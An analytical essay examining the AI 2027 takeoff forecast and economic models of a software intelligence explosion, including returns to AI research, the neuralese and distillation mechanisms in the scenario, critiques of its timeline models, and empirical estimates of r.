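Professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected slower progress. Four of them estimated the first gap at 0.55 years instead of 0.3, and three estimated the second at one year instead of 0.3. By those estimates, the two gaps would take about a year and a half, which is still a fast takeoff.

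#### Can better judgement get round the bottlenecks?

The tasks that AI cannot do might still limit the speed of progress, as in the case for gradual automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limit applies only if research consists of the same tasks as before. AI with better research taste would choose more informative experiments. If researchers learned four times as much from each experiment, progress would be four times as fast, even if each experiment took just as long to run.

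This reply works in principle, but only if taste in choosing experiments improves far beyond the human range. The eight researchers' median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best person, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

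Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible taste is at least 1,000 times better than the best humans'. They argue that the spread of ability among researchers shows no sign of flattening at the top, so the limit is unlikely to lie just above the best person alive. They call this highly speculative. Their argument is a fair reason to expect some room for improvement, but we can't tell from it whether the remaining gain is threefold or a thousandfold, and the third gap depends on the size of that gain.

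AI 2027 also uses a high estimate of r, the returns to software research. It assumes that 1.5 times as much accumulated research raises the multiplier fivefold, which implies an r of about 4, whereas Davidson's estimate in early 2025 was 1.2. It argues that Davidson's figure is lower because it mostly measures how much cheaper existing capabilities become and gives too little weight to capabilities that older methods could never have reached.

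### Which parts of the scenario go beyond today's methods?

AI 2027 includes new architectures, so its progress doesn't come from scaling alone. Whether it includes a new paradigm depends on how far each change departs from today's basic approach.

| Technical change | First appears in | Precedent | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous training on data from earlier versions | Agent-2 | Companies already used model-generated training data | Ordinary software progress |
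| Iterated distillation and amplification | Agent-3 | AlphaGo, the Go-playing program | Ordinary software progress |
| Reasoning in internal vectors instead of text | Agent-3 | A 2024 research paper from Meta | New architecture, same paradigm |
| Long-term memory stored as vectors | Agent-3 | Text-based memory in chatbots and agents | New component, same paradigm |
| Much more efficient learning | Agent-4 | None in the story | Probably the same paradigm |
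| Redesigning a network by understanding it | Agent-5 | Research into how small networks do addition | Arguably a new paradigm |

#### Thinking without words

Current language models reason by writing text. Each token a model writes is the only thing its last layers pass back to its first layers for the next step. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, while the vectors that pass between layers contain thousands of numbers. Agent-3 feeds these vectors, which could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token, directly back to its early layers. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "neuralese" because people would find the vectors hard to interpret.

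Neuralese makes training slower. A normal model can train on every token of a sentence at once, because the correct earlier tokens are already known. With neuralese, the model must work out each vector before moving on to the next token. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that this is why leading companies had not adopted neuralese by 2025. They expect it to become worthwhile by April 2027, as techniques improve and more training happens after the initial text-prediction stage.

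Neuralese requires a new architecture, but the network is still large and still learns by gradient descent. The takeoff may not need neuralese. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the first AI to automate research might still think mostly in English, which would make the story safer. In the slowdown ending, Safer-1 works without neuralese and still speeds up research 20-fold, enough to do 19 years of human research in under a year. That is only partial evidence, since in the story OpenBrain builds Safer-1 with help from Agent-4, which uses neuralese.

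#### Learning from expensive answers

The other breakthrough in March 2027 has two steps. In amplification, OpenBrain spends far more compute than usual on a problem, for instance by letting a model think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. In distillation, it trains a new model to reach the same result quickly and with less compute. The new model gives better answers when it is amplified in turn, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo reached superhuman strength this way, using a search through possible moves as the amplification step.

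The method stays within deep learning, but it is uncertain how the company would recognise a good answer. Versions of the cycle have worked for years in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. In the scenario, models have also become good at judging subjective work such as the quality of research. Salvaggio disagrees with Chan and colleagues on this point, and the scenario assumes that such judgements can be automated. If models can't make them reliably, Agent-3 could still become a superhuman coder, but its research taste would be much harder to train.

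#### Agent-5 and the end of gradient descent

The story is less clear about how Agent-4 was made. One passage says it began as a copy of Agent-3 and improved through further training with new learning algorithms. A footnote in *AI 2027* instead describes a promising architecture that OpenBrain tested at small scale and then trained for about three weeks on a large share of its chips. In both accounts, Agent-4 is a neural network that learns from data. It needs far less compute to learn a skill than earlier models, but it is still about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain.

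Agent-5 departs further from present methods. Agent-4 creates it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its answers. Agent-4 works out which algorithms tiny networks have learned, adapts its techniques to larger networks, then analyses itself and rewrites much of its own network as readable code. *AI 2027* gives two reasons why this could make AI more capable. First, gradient descent makes only small adjustments, so it can get stuck when a better design would require a large change, which a designer who understands the network can make directly. Second, networks often learn complicated rules of thumb for tasks that have an exact method, such as arithmetic, and Agent-4 could replace these rules with something like a built-in calculator.

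The result is part neural network and part ordinary program. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "arguably a completely new paradigm", though they note that neural networks would still be involved. That seems right, because its abilities originally come from gradient descent but a designer makes the decisive improvements.

Agent-5 arrives in November 2027, after the multiplier has already reached 50, so the new paradigm is a result of the fast takeoff rather than its cause. Kokotajlo and colleagues count changes of paradigm as ordinary algorithmic progress, and give the earlier move from game-playing systems to large language models as an example. The new paradigm may still be necessary for the ending, because by September OpenBrain is approaching "the limits of the Agent-4 paradigm". If nobody found a way past those limits, the scenario would stop at AI that outperforms every human researcher,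 short of superintelligence.

#### If the obstacle comes earlier

A new idea might also be necessary much sooner, between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher. The estimate that humans alone would take four years to close this gap combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that there is no gap. They give a 25 per cent chance that the missing skills only require new training environments, which people could build in about two years. They give a 30 per cent chance that those environments also need much more compute, which would take about five years.

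The remaining 30 per cent covers a scientific problem. AI scientists may need to learn from far less data than AI coders, for example, which current architectures and training algorithms may not allow. Or judging research may differ so much from checking code that it requires a new method. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people would take about five years to solve such a problem, with a range of 2 to 15. At a multiplier of 5, five years of work takes one year, or less if the multiplier rises in the meantime.

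On this view, today's paradigm might be unable to produce a superhuman researcher but still produce AI coders that help people find a new paradigm. Faster coding helps most when researchers know what to try and are waiting for someone to build it. If they need an idea that nobody has had, 100 times as much code might speed up the search by much less than five times. It would probably still help somewhat, because more experiments give researchers more chances to find the idea. The forecast applies the same multiplier in both cases, which makes it too optimistic when a new idea is needed.

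### The dispute over the starting date

Another supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), uses two models to estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler one extends the trend in AI "time horizons" measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80 per cent reliability, a leading public model of March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that horizons were doubling about every 4.5 months, and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years.

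At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings, which would take 73 months at a constant pace, until spring 2031. But Lifland also gave a 45 per cent probability to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The same doublings would then take about 37 months, until spring 2028. He and Jurkovic defended this trend by observing that doublings had become faster in 2024, and by arguing that moving from one-month to two-month tasks requires less learning than moving from one-day to two-day tasks.

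The other model starts from a benchmark of AI engineering tasks, which the forecasters expected AI systems to master around 2026. It then adds time for the differences between the benchmark and real work, such as very large codebases, vague instructions and a lack of automatic tests. Lifland's median estimates of the time needed add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress. The model shortens that total because AI speeds up research in the meantime.

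The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and found serious faults. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argues, among other things, that the superexponential curve lacks a good justification and that the more complicated model is no better than the simple one.

The forecast depends mostly on the chosen shape of the curve and very little on how capable current systems are, which is a problem. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, whatever it was at the beginning. If AI systems had started with a horizon of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, they would have reached a ten-year horizon only about four months later, compared with more than two years later on the steady trend.

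The scenario's team replied that their model was still the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve it. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees with titotal about the curve but argues that an imperfect model can still help people make decisions. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds much of the substance of titotal's critique useful but argues that titotal asks the model to match past data too closely.

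Lifland changed the models in May 2025. His median for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in the simpler model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. titotal thought the update addressed some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland's overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the models, was already 2030 at publication.

In December 2025, the forecasters also reported a programming error. The second model was supposed to increase the speed-up from AI gradually between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 now and 8.5 at the end, the speed-up halfway should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error had made the median forecast about nine months earlier.

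This kind of error would matter far less to the takeoff forecast, because the multipliers there are already well above 1. Calculating the first gap by the corrected method lengthens that gap by only about three days. The critique of the time-horizon trend also concerns when the takeoff begins, not how long it lasts, so a superhuman coder that arrived in 2030 could still lead to superintelligence within a year.

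titotal's broader complaint, that people base important decisions on models with weak foundations, applies to both forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast in December 2025 saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable with so little evidence. They published a new model of both timelines and takeoff the same month.

### How the first year turned out

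In 2026, the scenario's team judged that AI progress during 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and they later put the figure at "more like 75%". The scenario has the superhuman coder arriving 23 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the coder would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028, and at 75 per cent it would arrive in the autumn of 2027.

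The grade is useful evidence about the starting date but not much evidence about the takeoff. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their predictions for 2025 and 2026 mainly on extending existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Feedback from automated research becomes important only in 2027, and they warned that their uncertainty increases substantially from then on. Even if progress in 2025 had matched the story exactly, the multiplier could still stop at 5.

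## What returns to research would the feedback loop need?

In AI 2027, the multiplier rises from 5 to 2,000 because each improvement in software speeds up the search for the next one. It could instead level off early, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate when r equals 1, and slows when r is below 1.

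### How the threshold arises

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the threshold with an imaginary workforce of AI researchers. At the start, the available chips can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month. The papers reduce the compute each researcher needs, and after two papers the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling requires more papers than the last.

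Suppose the number of papers needed to double the workforce triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18. One researcher takes two months to write the first 2 papers, two researchers take three months to write the next 6, and four researchers take four and a half months to write the next 18. Because the work triples while the workforce only doubles, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

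If the requirement grows by only half each time, from 2 papers to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1.1 months. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a requirement that exactly doubles each time, because twice as many researchers then do twice as much work in the same time.

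The general calculation has four steps.

1. Software efficiency S grows in proportion to cumulative research effort E raised to the power r, so S ∝ E^r. Doubling S therefore takes a 2^(1/r)-fold increase in E.
2. With research fully automated on fixed chips, the amount of research done each month is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers.
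3. The growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of E, which is the month's research divided by all the research so far. The month's research is proportional to S, and the research so far is proportional to S^(1/r), so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r).
4. Each time S doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/r), and the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

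In the paper-writing examples, r is 0.63 when the requirement triples and 1.71 when it grows by half. The table shows the results for other values if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 53 months | Unlimited |
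| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 months | Unlimited |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain, about the increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The loop would take a little over six months to produce that gain at r = 1.2, Davidson's estimate in early 2025, and almost four and a half years at r = 0.7.

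The one-month first doubling is a rough guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and suppose that a huge automated workforce might cut this to a month or two. They choose one month to account for improvements in AI's capabilities as well as its cost. If the first doubling took three months instead, every duration in the table would triple. A company could start quickly or slowly whether its returns are high or low.

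### What the calculation assumes

The second step needs AI that can do every research task. Eth and Davidson define this as AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. If some tasks still need people, doubling the number of AI researchers does not double the amount of research.

For this calculation, Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when an improvement lets AI systems do as much extra research as running twice as many copies would. Making a model smarter therefore counts the same as making it run on less compute, if both add the same amount to research. Without this rule, a threshold of 1 would have no clear meaning, because doubling a benchmark score need not double the research AI can do. The compute needed to run AI matters most directly, since it determines how many AI researchers the company's chips can support. More efficient training helps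 less directly, by letting the company train a larger and more capable model with the same compute.

The weakest part of this approach is that it treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds trading quality for quantity more believable within a single task, where a company might get similar value from one excellent attempt or many cheap ones.

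The assumption that r stays constant has some support from history. The unit cost of aircraft, ships, transistors and solar panels has often fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production. In the wider economy, the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while income per person grew at a slower, roughly constant rate. Eth and Davidson see this as the pattern their formula predicts, but they accept that a different formula could overturn their analysis and that the evidence is indirect. The falling production costs, for instance, partly reflect workers getting better at a repeated job.

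Two further assumptions favour an explosion. The calculation leaves out training time, so each improvement takes effect immediately. It also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, although past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The same threshold appears in a standard model of economic growth. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain why economies did not grow faster as they employed more researchers. In the version that Tadepalli applies to AI,

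rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research in progress and δ is a constant. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, describes duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the amount of research stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 29 per cent each time A doubles.

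If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to software efficiency, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. This is again the condition r > 1, where r = λ/β.

In Jones's model, better technology does not produce more researchers, so growth continues only because population growth supplies them. Automated research removes this limit. Chan and colleagues calculate that, under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

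The speed of an explosion depends on λ as well as r. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ × (1 − 1/r)). At r = 1.2, the infinite series of doublings takes about nine months without duplicated effort (λ = 1, as in the table) and about 18 months at λ = 0.5. When r is below 1, duplication makes progress slow down less sharply. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.16 times as long as the last if λ = 0.5, compared with 1.35 times without duplication.

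Historical data mostly give the ratio λ/β rather than the size of either parameter. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research. A company could therefore have good evidence that r is above 1 and still not know whether its software would take nine months or eighteen to run through the series. Eth and Davidson expect less duplication among AI researchers than among people, because copies can share databases and agree on a plan before splitting up. But identical copies may also share blind spots.

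*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts with the same equation but uses r for the combined exponent 1 + λ − β. With no duplication, an r of 1.2 under Eth and Davidson's definition is about 1.17 under Ord's. The two versions of r cross 1 at the same point, so both give the same condition for accelerating progress.

Ord also notes that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of AI labour, rather than of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors smarter if that helped more than improving their efficiency.

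### Fast progress with r below 1

Automation speeds up research even if it does not make progress accelerate indefinitely. A company that replaces a few thousand researchers with AI equivalent to millions gets a large one-off increase in research effort. The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating after that.

Suppose the increase cuts the first doubling of software efficiency to one month, and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, and progress is much slower after that. Eth and Davidson compare this with their rough estimate that leading AI systems have recently improved about 64-fold a year, through growth in computing power as well as better software. A feedback loop that fizzles in this way would therefore sustain roughly the present pace of progress for about a year without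 any new chips, starting from AI that can already do all AI research.

A larger initial increase in speed makes the fizzle more dramatic. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, software would double about 30 times in the first year, equal to about five years of progress at the recent rate. The second year would bring only about a year and a half of progress at that rate, and the third about one year. Eth and Davidson think a much faster fizzle than this is very unlikely.

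An r below 1 therefore does little to reassure a government that has a year to respond, since most of the progress comes at the beginning. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed the same, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, though the curve would not look explosive.

The early speed-up also makes the evidence hard to interpret. Automating research tasks itself increases the amount of research, so while AI is taking over those tasks, software may double faster and faster even if r is below 1. Tadepalli therefore uses "software intelligence explosion" only for acceleration that continues as technology advances, not for a temporary rise in the growth rate.

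### Why returns above 1 need not last

No fixed set of chips can run infinitely capable software, so r must eventually fall to zero. The size of a software intelligence explosion depends on how much software can improve before r falls below 1.

Eth and Davidson compare AI training with human learning to judge how much more efficient training could become. They use an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, which adds up to about 10²⁴ over the 30 years it takes a person to become a productive adult. The largest AI training runs when they wrote used close to 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times as many, and they expect the first AI able to automate all AI research to use far more. They conclude that training could become many times more efficient before it matched human learning. This is a good reason to think that more efficient methods exist, but it does not show how much research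 it would take to find them, which is what r measures.

Returns could also fall gradually. Suppose the second doubling of software needs 1.8 times as much research as the first, the third needs 1.85 times as much as the second, and the multiple keeps rising by 0.05 with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a month, the fifth takes 23 days. The sixth takes the same time, because the multiple has reached 2, and every later doubling is slower than the one before. The loop stays close to the threshold for most of this period, but the company still gets its thousandfold gain in about eight and a half months. So even returns that soon fall below 1 can allow a lot of progress if the first doublings are fast.

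If returns fall as software approaches its limits, a company that automates research early has more improvements left to find than one that does so later. Eth and Davidson therefore expect an explosion to be more likely if full automation comes soon.

The limit on software progress may depend on the type of AI. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best design for present chips, the information available in training data and the limits of an algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network might be far less capable than the best possible software on the same hardware. In that case, a feedback loop could begin with today's methods and then fade unless the automated researchers found a new paradigm.

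Steady exponential growth would require returns of exactly 1, which looks like an improbable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that human decisions could produce steady growth anyway. During the COVID pandemic, governments tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, which kept the average number of people each patient infected close to 1 for long periods. Governments might similarly slow AI research whenever progress seemed too fast. They would need to observe the pace and control it in time, which would be much harder if software were doubling every few days.

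### When people still do part of the work

Research can go at most ten times as fast if people must still do 10 per cent of it and every result requires all the tasks in fixed proportions.

The cap is higher if extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human work. If people can review only a few research proposals a day, for example, AI systems might test more of the proposals beforehand and reject the poor ones. Tadepalli gives a general formula:

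maximum speed-up = 1 / h^(1/(1 − σ))

Here h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily work on one kind of task replaces work on another. If h is 10 per cent, the speed-up is capped at 10 when σ = 0, where no replacement is possible, and at 100 when σ = 0.5. Reaching the cap of 100 would take unlimited AI labour. At σ = 0.5, the speed-up is about 55 with AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff, and about 93 with 1,000 times the staff.

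These figures describe the amount of research done. Progress would speed up by less because some of the effort would be duplicated. If λ were 0.5, ten times as much research would make progress only about three times as fast.

A cap at one moment does not rule out an explosion, because AI may keep taking over tasks. If tasks cannot replace one another, the cap rises from 10 to 20 when the human share falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and to 100 when it falls to 1 per cent. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does everything, yet progress can still accelerate indefinitely if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the efficiency of AI on the tasks it already does and the cap set by human work. Without substitution between tasks, more than doubling the cap means cutting the human share by more than half.

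Gains in AI's efficiency can't make up for a failure to learn new tasks, or vice versa. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the work left to people determines the pace. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of costs. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more of the work. A company with 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of another 5,000 cannot get more than 6,000 researchers' worth of work, whatever share of the tasks AI can do.

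The period before full automation is therefore more informative than in Eth and Davidson's model, because a company can observe how quickly the human share is shrinking. But the condition describes what happens as technology advances without limit, and a brief acceleration could still be enormous. Tadepalli's model also treats better-than-human skill at a task as a gain in efficiency on that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is central to the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Tadepalli says full automation would need a different model.

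*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, turns a similar condition into a target that a company could check. It multiplies three quantities: the return to research, λ/β; the percentage increase in research when AI capability rises by 1 per cent; and the percentage increase in capability when the underlying technology improves by 1 per cent. If the product is greater than 1, the loop can sustain its own acceleration.

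They express this in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under their model, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, research productivity would double with every five points.

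The target applies to research as a whole, including the parts that depend on computing power, so staff output on their own tasks would have to rise by more than 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from two years of AI progress that the gain is currently below the target. They expect it to increase because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

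### How long each round of improvement takes

The formulas so far treat progress as continuous, with each small improvement in software immediately adding to the research workforce. At r = 1.2, the fourteenth doubling takes less than a week and the thirtieth takes about a day. After about nine months, the curve reaches a vertical asymptote, a date by which it would pass every finite level.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and treats the asymptote as a sign of where the model must stop matching reality. He mainly disputes the assumption that faster-than-exponential growth must approach an asymptote. That is true in the simple power-law model, but he shows that it need not be true in others. For example, if each AI researcher became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, growth would accelerate forever without reaching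 an asymptote. Ord thinks this case would matter little on its own, since a small amount of duplicated effort could prevent it.

His stronger argument concerns what he calls the generation time, the time needed to turn research into better AI researchers. Suppose each round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply software's efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, software is 1,024 times as efficient, and the doubling time has fallen from 3 months to 1.5, then 1, then 0.75. But the doubling time never reaches zero, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Efficiency therefore stays finite, however large the gain from each round.

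An asymptote requires rounds to get shorter quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The total time is finite if each round takes half as long as the one before, but it grows without limit if the tenth round takes a tenth as long as the first, the hundredth takes a hundredth as long, and so on. If the total time is finite, the gains in each round can be quite small, as long as they add up without limit.

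Eth and Davidson recognised a similar requirement for training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75 per cent, any number fits into eight months. Shortening runs uses up some of the gains from better software, though. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company might use a factor of 3 to shorten the run, leaving a factor of 10 for a larger system. An explosion with no end would need r to stay above 1 even after part of the gains had gone into shortening runs.

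Ord considers it very unlikely that the generation time could fall close to zero. Changing the instructions and tools around a model may take seconds, but that is a small part of AI development, and he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining, the long initial stage of training, takes months. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would start at its human pace, accelerate as automation shortened each round, and settle at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter. Finally, it would level off as the software approached its limits.

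The steady phase also depends on each round improving software by the same percentage. If the percentage kept rising, progress would keep accelerating even with rounds of fixed length. Ord's result therefore rules out infinite progress in a finite time under realistic delays, but not extremely fast progress. The difference between infinite progress and a thousandfold gain within a year may matter very little to a company or government.

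A company that found r above 1 over some range would have evidence for an explosion, but it would not know whether returns would stay high or how short the rounds could become. Finding r below 1 would not rule out an explosion, because faster growth later could make up for the shortfall. Ord suggests that leading companies might have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage when models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

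Returns are also hard to measure because the result depends on the scale chosen. The same progress in computer chess is roughly linear in Elo, the standard rating system for players, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could even become infinite for a model that never failed at the kinds of task in the test, even though the model might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas. If returns are close to the threshold between progress that speeds up and progress that fades, rough measurements may not show which side they are on.

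## Do measured returns to AI research reach that level?

Nobody has yet seen AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so every estimate of r comes from a period when people did most of the work. Estimates for AI and related software range from about 0.3 to 4, on both sides of the threshold of 1. The same data can give an estimate above or below 1, depending on what counts as research or progress.

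### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency, measured by how fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls, by the growth rate of research input. If software efficiency doubles every six months and research input doubles every twelve, each doubling of input brings two doublings of efficiency, and r is 2. This works only if both have grown at steady rates for some time. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, consider the method good enough for rough estimates but prefer to fit statistical models when the data allow.

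Ho and Whitfill (2025) apply the method to OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 a year means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, each year.

1. Software efficiency grows at 1.1 a year. Training a language model to a given standard takes about a third as much compute each year.
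2. OpenAI's spending on compute grows at 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold.
3. OpenAI's staff grows at 0.85 a year, or about 2.3-fold.
4. Compute makes up about 0.67 of research spending and staff the other 0.33. A company that spends its money well gets as much research from its last dollar of chips as from its last dollar of salaries, so these shares also measure how much each input contributes.
5. Research input therefore grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year.
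6. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96.

This result is so close to 1 that small changes can move it above or below 1. r would be 1.3 if staff were the only input and 0.85 if compute were. The rate of software progress is also uncertain. Epoch AI, which published both of these works, had estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months, close to the rate in step 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Doubling every 5 months gives an r of 1.4, and doubling every 14 months gives 0.5.

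Ho and Whitfill also tried counting published papers instead of OpenAI's staff and compute. For language models, this put r clearly above 1.

### Chess, vision and other software

In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. Their chess data end in 2024 and their computer vision data in 2022, so the figures are no longer current. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates.

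| Software | Measure of progress | Measure of research | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time for a given strength of play | Tests of proposed changes | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Efficiency of the solver | Authors of relevant papers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | Authors of relevant papers | 1.4 |
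| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Authors of relevant papers | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | Efficiency of the solver | Authors of relevant papers | 3.5 |

Chess has by far the best data. Developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, estimate how many rating points each new version gains. Researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, then compared the result with the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the work, gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above that estimate, so the data do not rule out returns that high.

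For each of the other four kinds of software, the researchers had only one data point, an average rate of progress over several years. They used it to narrow a broad range of possible values for r, so they could not test whether the underlying formula fits. All four median estimates are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1.

Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because chess has the best data. Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision because it relies on deep learning, the approach behind today's leading models. They discount the chess result because the algorithms Epoch studied do not use deep learning. That distinction is not clean, since Stockfish adopted neural networks in 2020 and improved abruptly when it did. Neither choice is obviously right, and switching from chess to computer vision raises r from 0.8 to 1.4.

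Returns in the wider economy are much lower. Economists estimated an r of about 0.32 for US productivity, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it tried to reproduce that figure. But Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware. Software research may therefore be unusually productive, but no general law of research gives the value of r for AI.

### How Eth and Davidson arrive at 0.5 to 2

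Eth and Davidson begin with the computer vision estimate of 1.4, which has a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. This estimate is based on the compute needed to train models, whereas the feedback loop depends more directly on the compute needed to run them.

Running efficiency and training efficiency can improve at different rates. If engineers get the same performance from a network half the size, it takes half as much compute to run but only a quarter as much to train, because DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper implies that a network half the size should also learn from half as much data. If all progress were of this kind, the compute needed to run models would fall at half the rate of the compute needed to train them, and an r of 1.4 would shrink to 0.7. But some techniques mainly reduce the compute needed to run models, and in image recognition OpenAI found almost the same doubling time for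 running efficiency (15 months) as for training efficiency (16 months). Eth and Davidson therefore treat the two rates as roughly equal, which is reasonable but relies heavily on evidence from one field.

Two adjustments then raise the estimate. One counts improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, prompting and the software that lets a model use tools, along with better training algorithms. Anthropic informally estimated that the post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, compared with 2.8-fold for better training algorithms. Multiplied together, the two would be worth about 8.4-fold a year, roughly twice the exponential growth rate of either alone. If research input grew at the same rate as before, r would roughly double.

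The other upward adjustment is for new abilities. Teaching a model to act as a helpful assistant instead of just continuing a text does not reduce the compute needed to match earlier results, so efficiency measurements miss it. Eth and Davidson think this adjustment might double r again.

Applying both adjustments in full would raise the estimate from 1.4 to 5.6. Eth and Davidson settle on a range of 1 to 4, partly because the adjustments rest on rough judgement. The adjustments may also overlap. As Eth and Davidson point out, a company can use more efficient training to make an equally good model for less money or a better model for the same price, but it can't get the full gain both ways.

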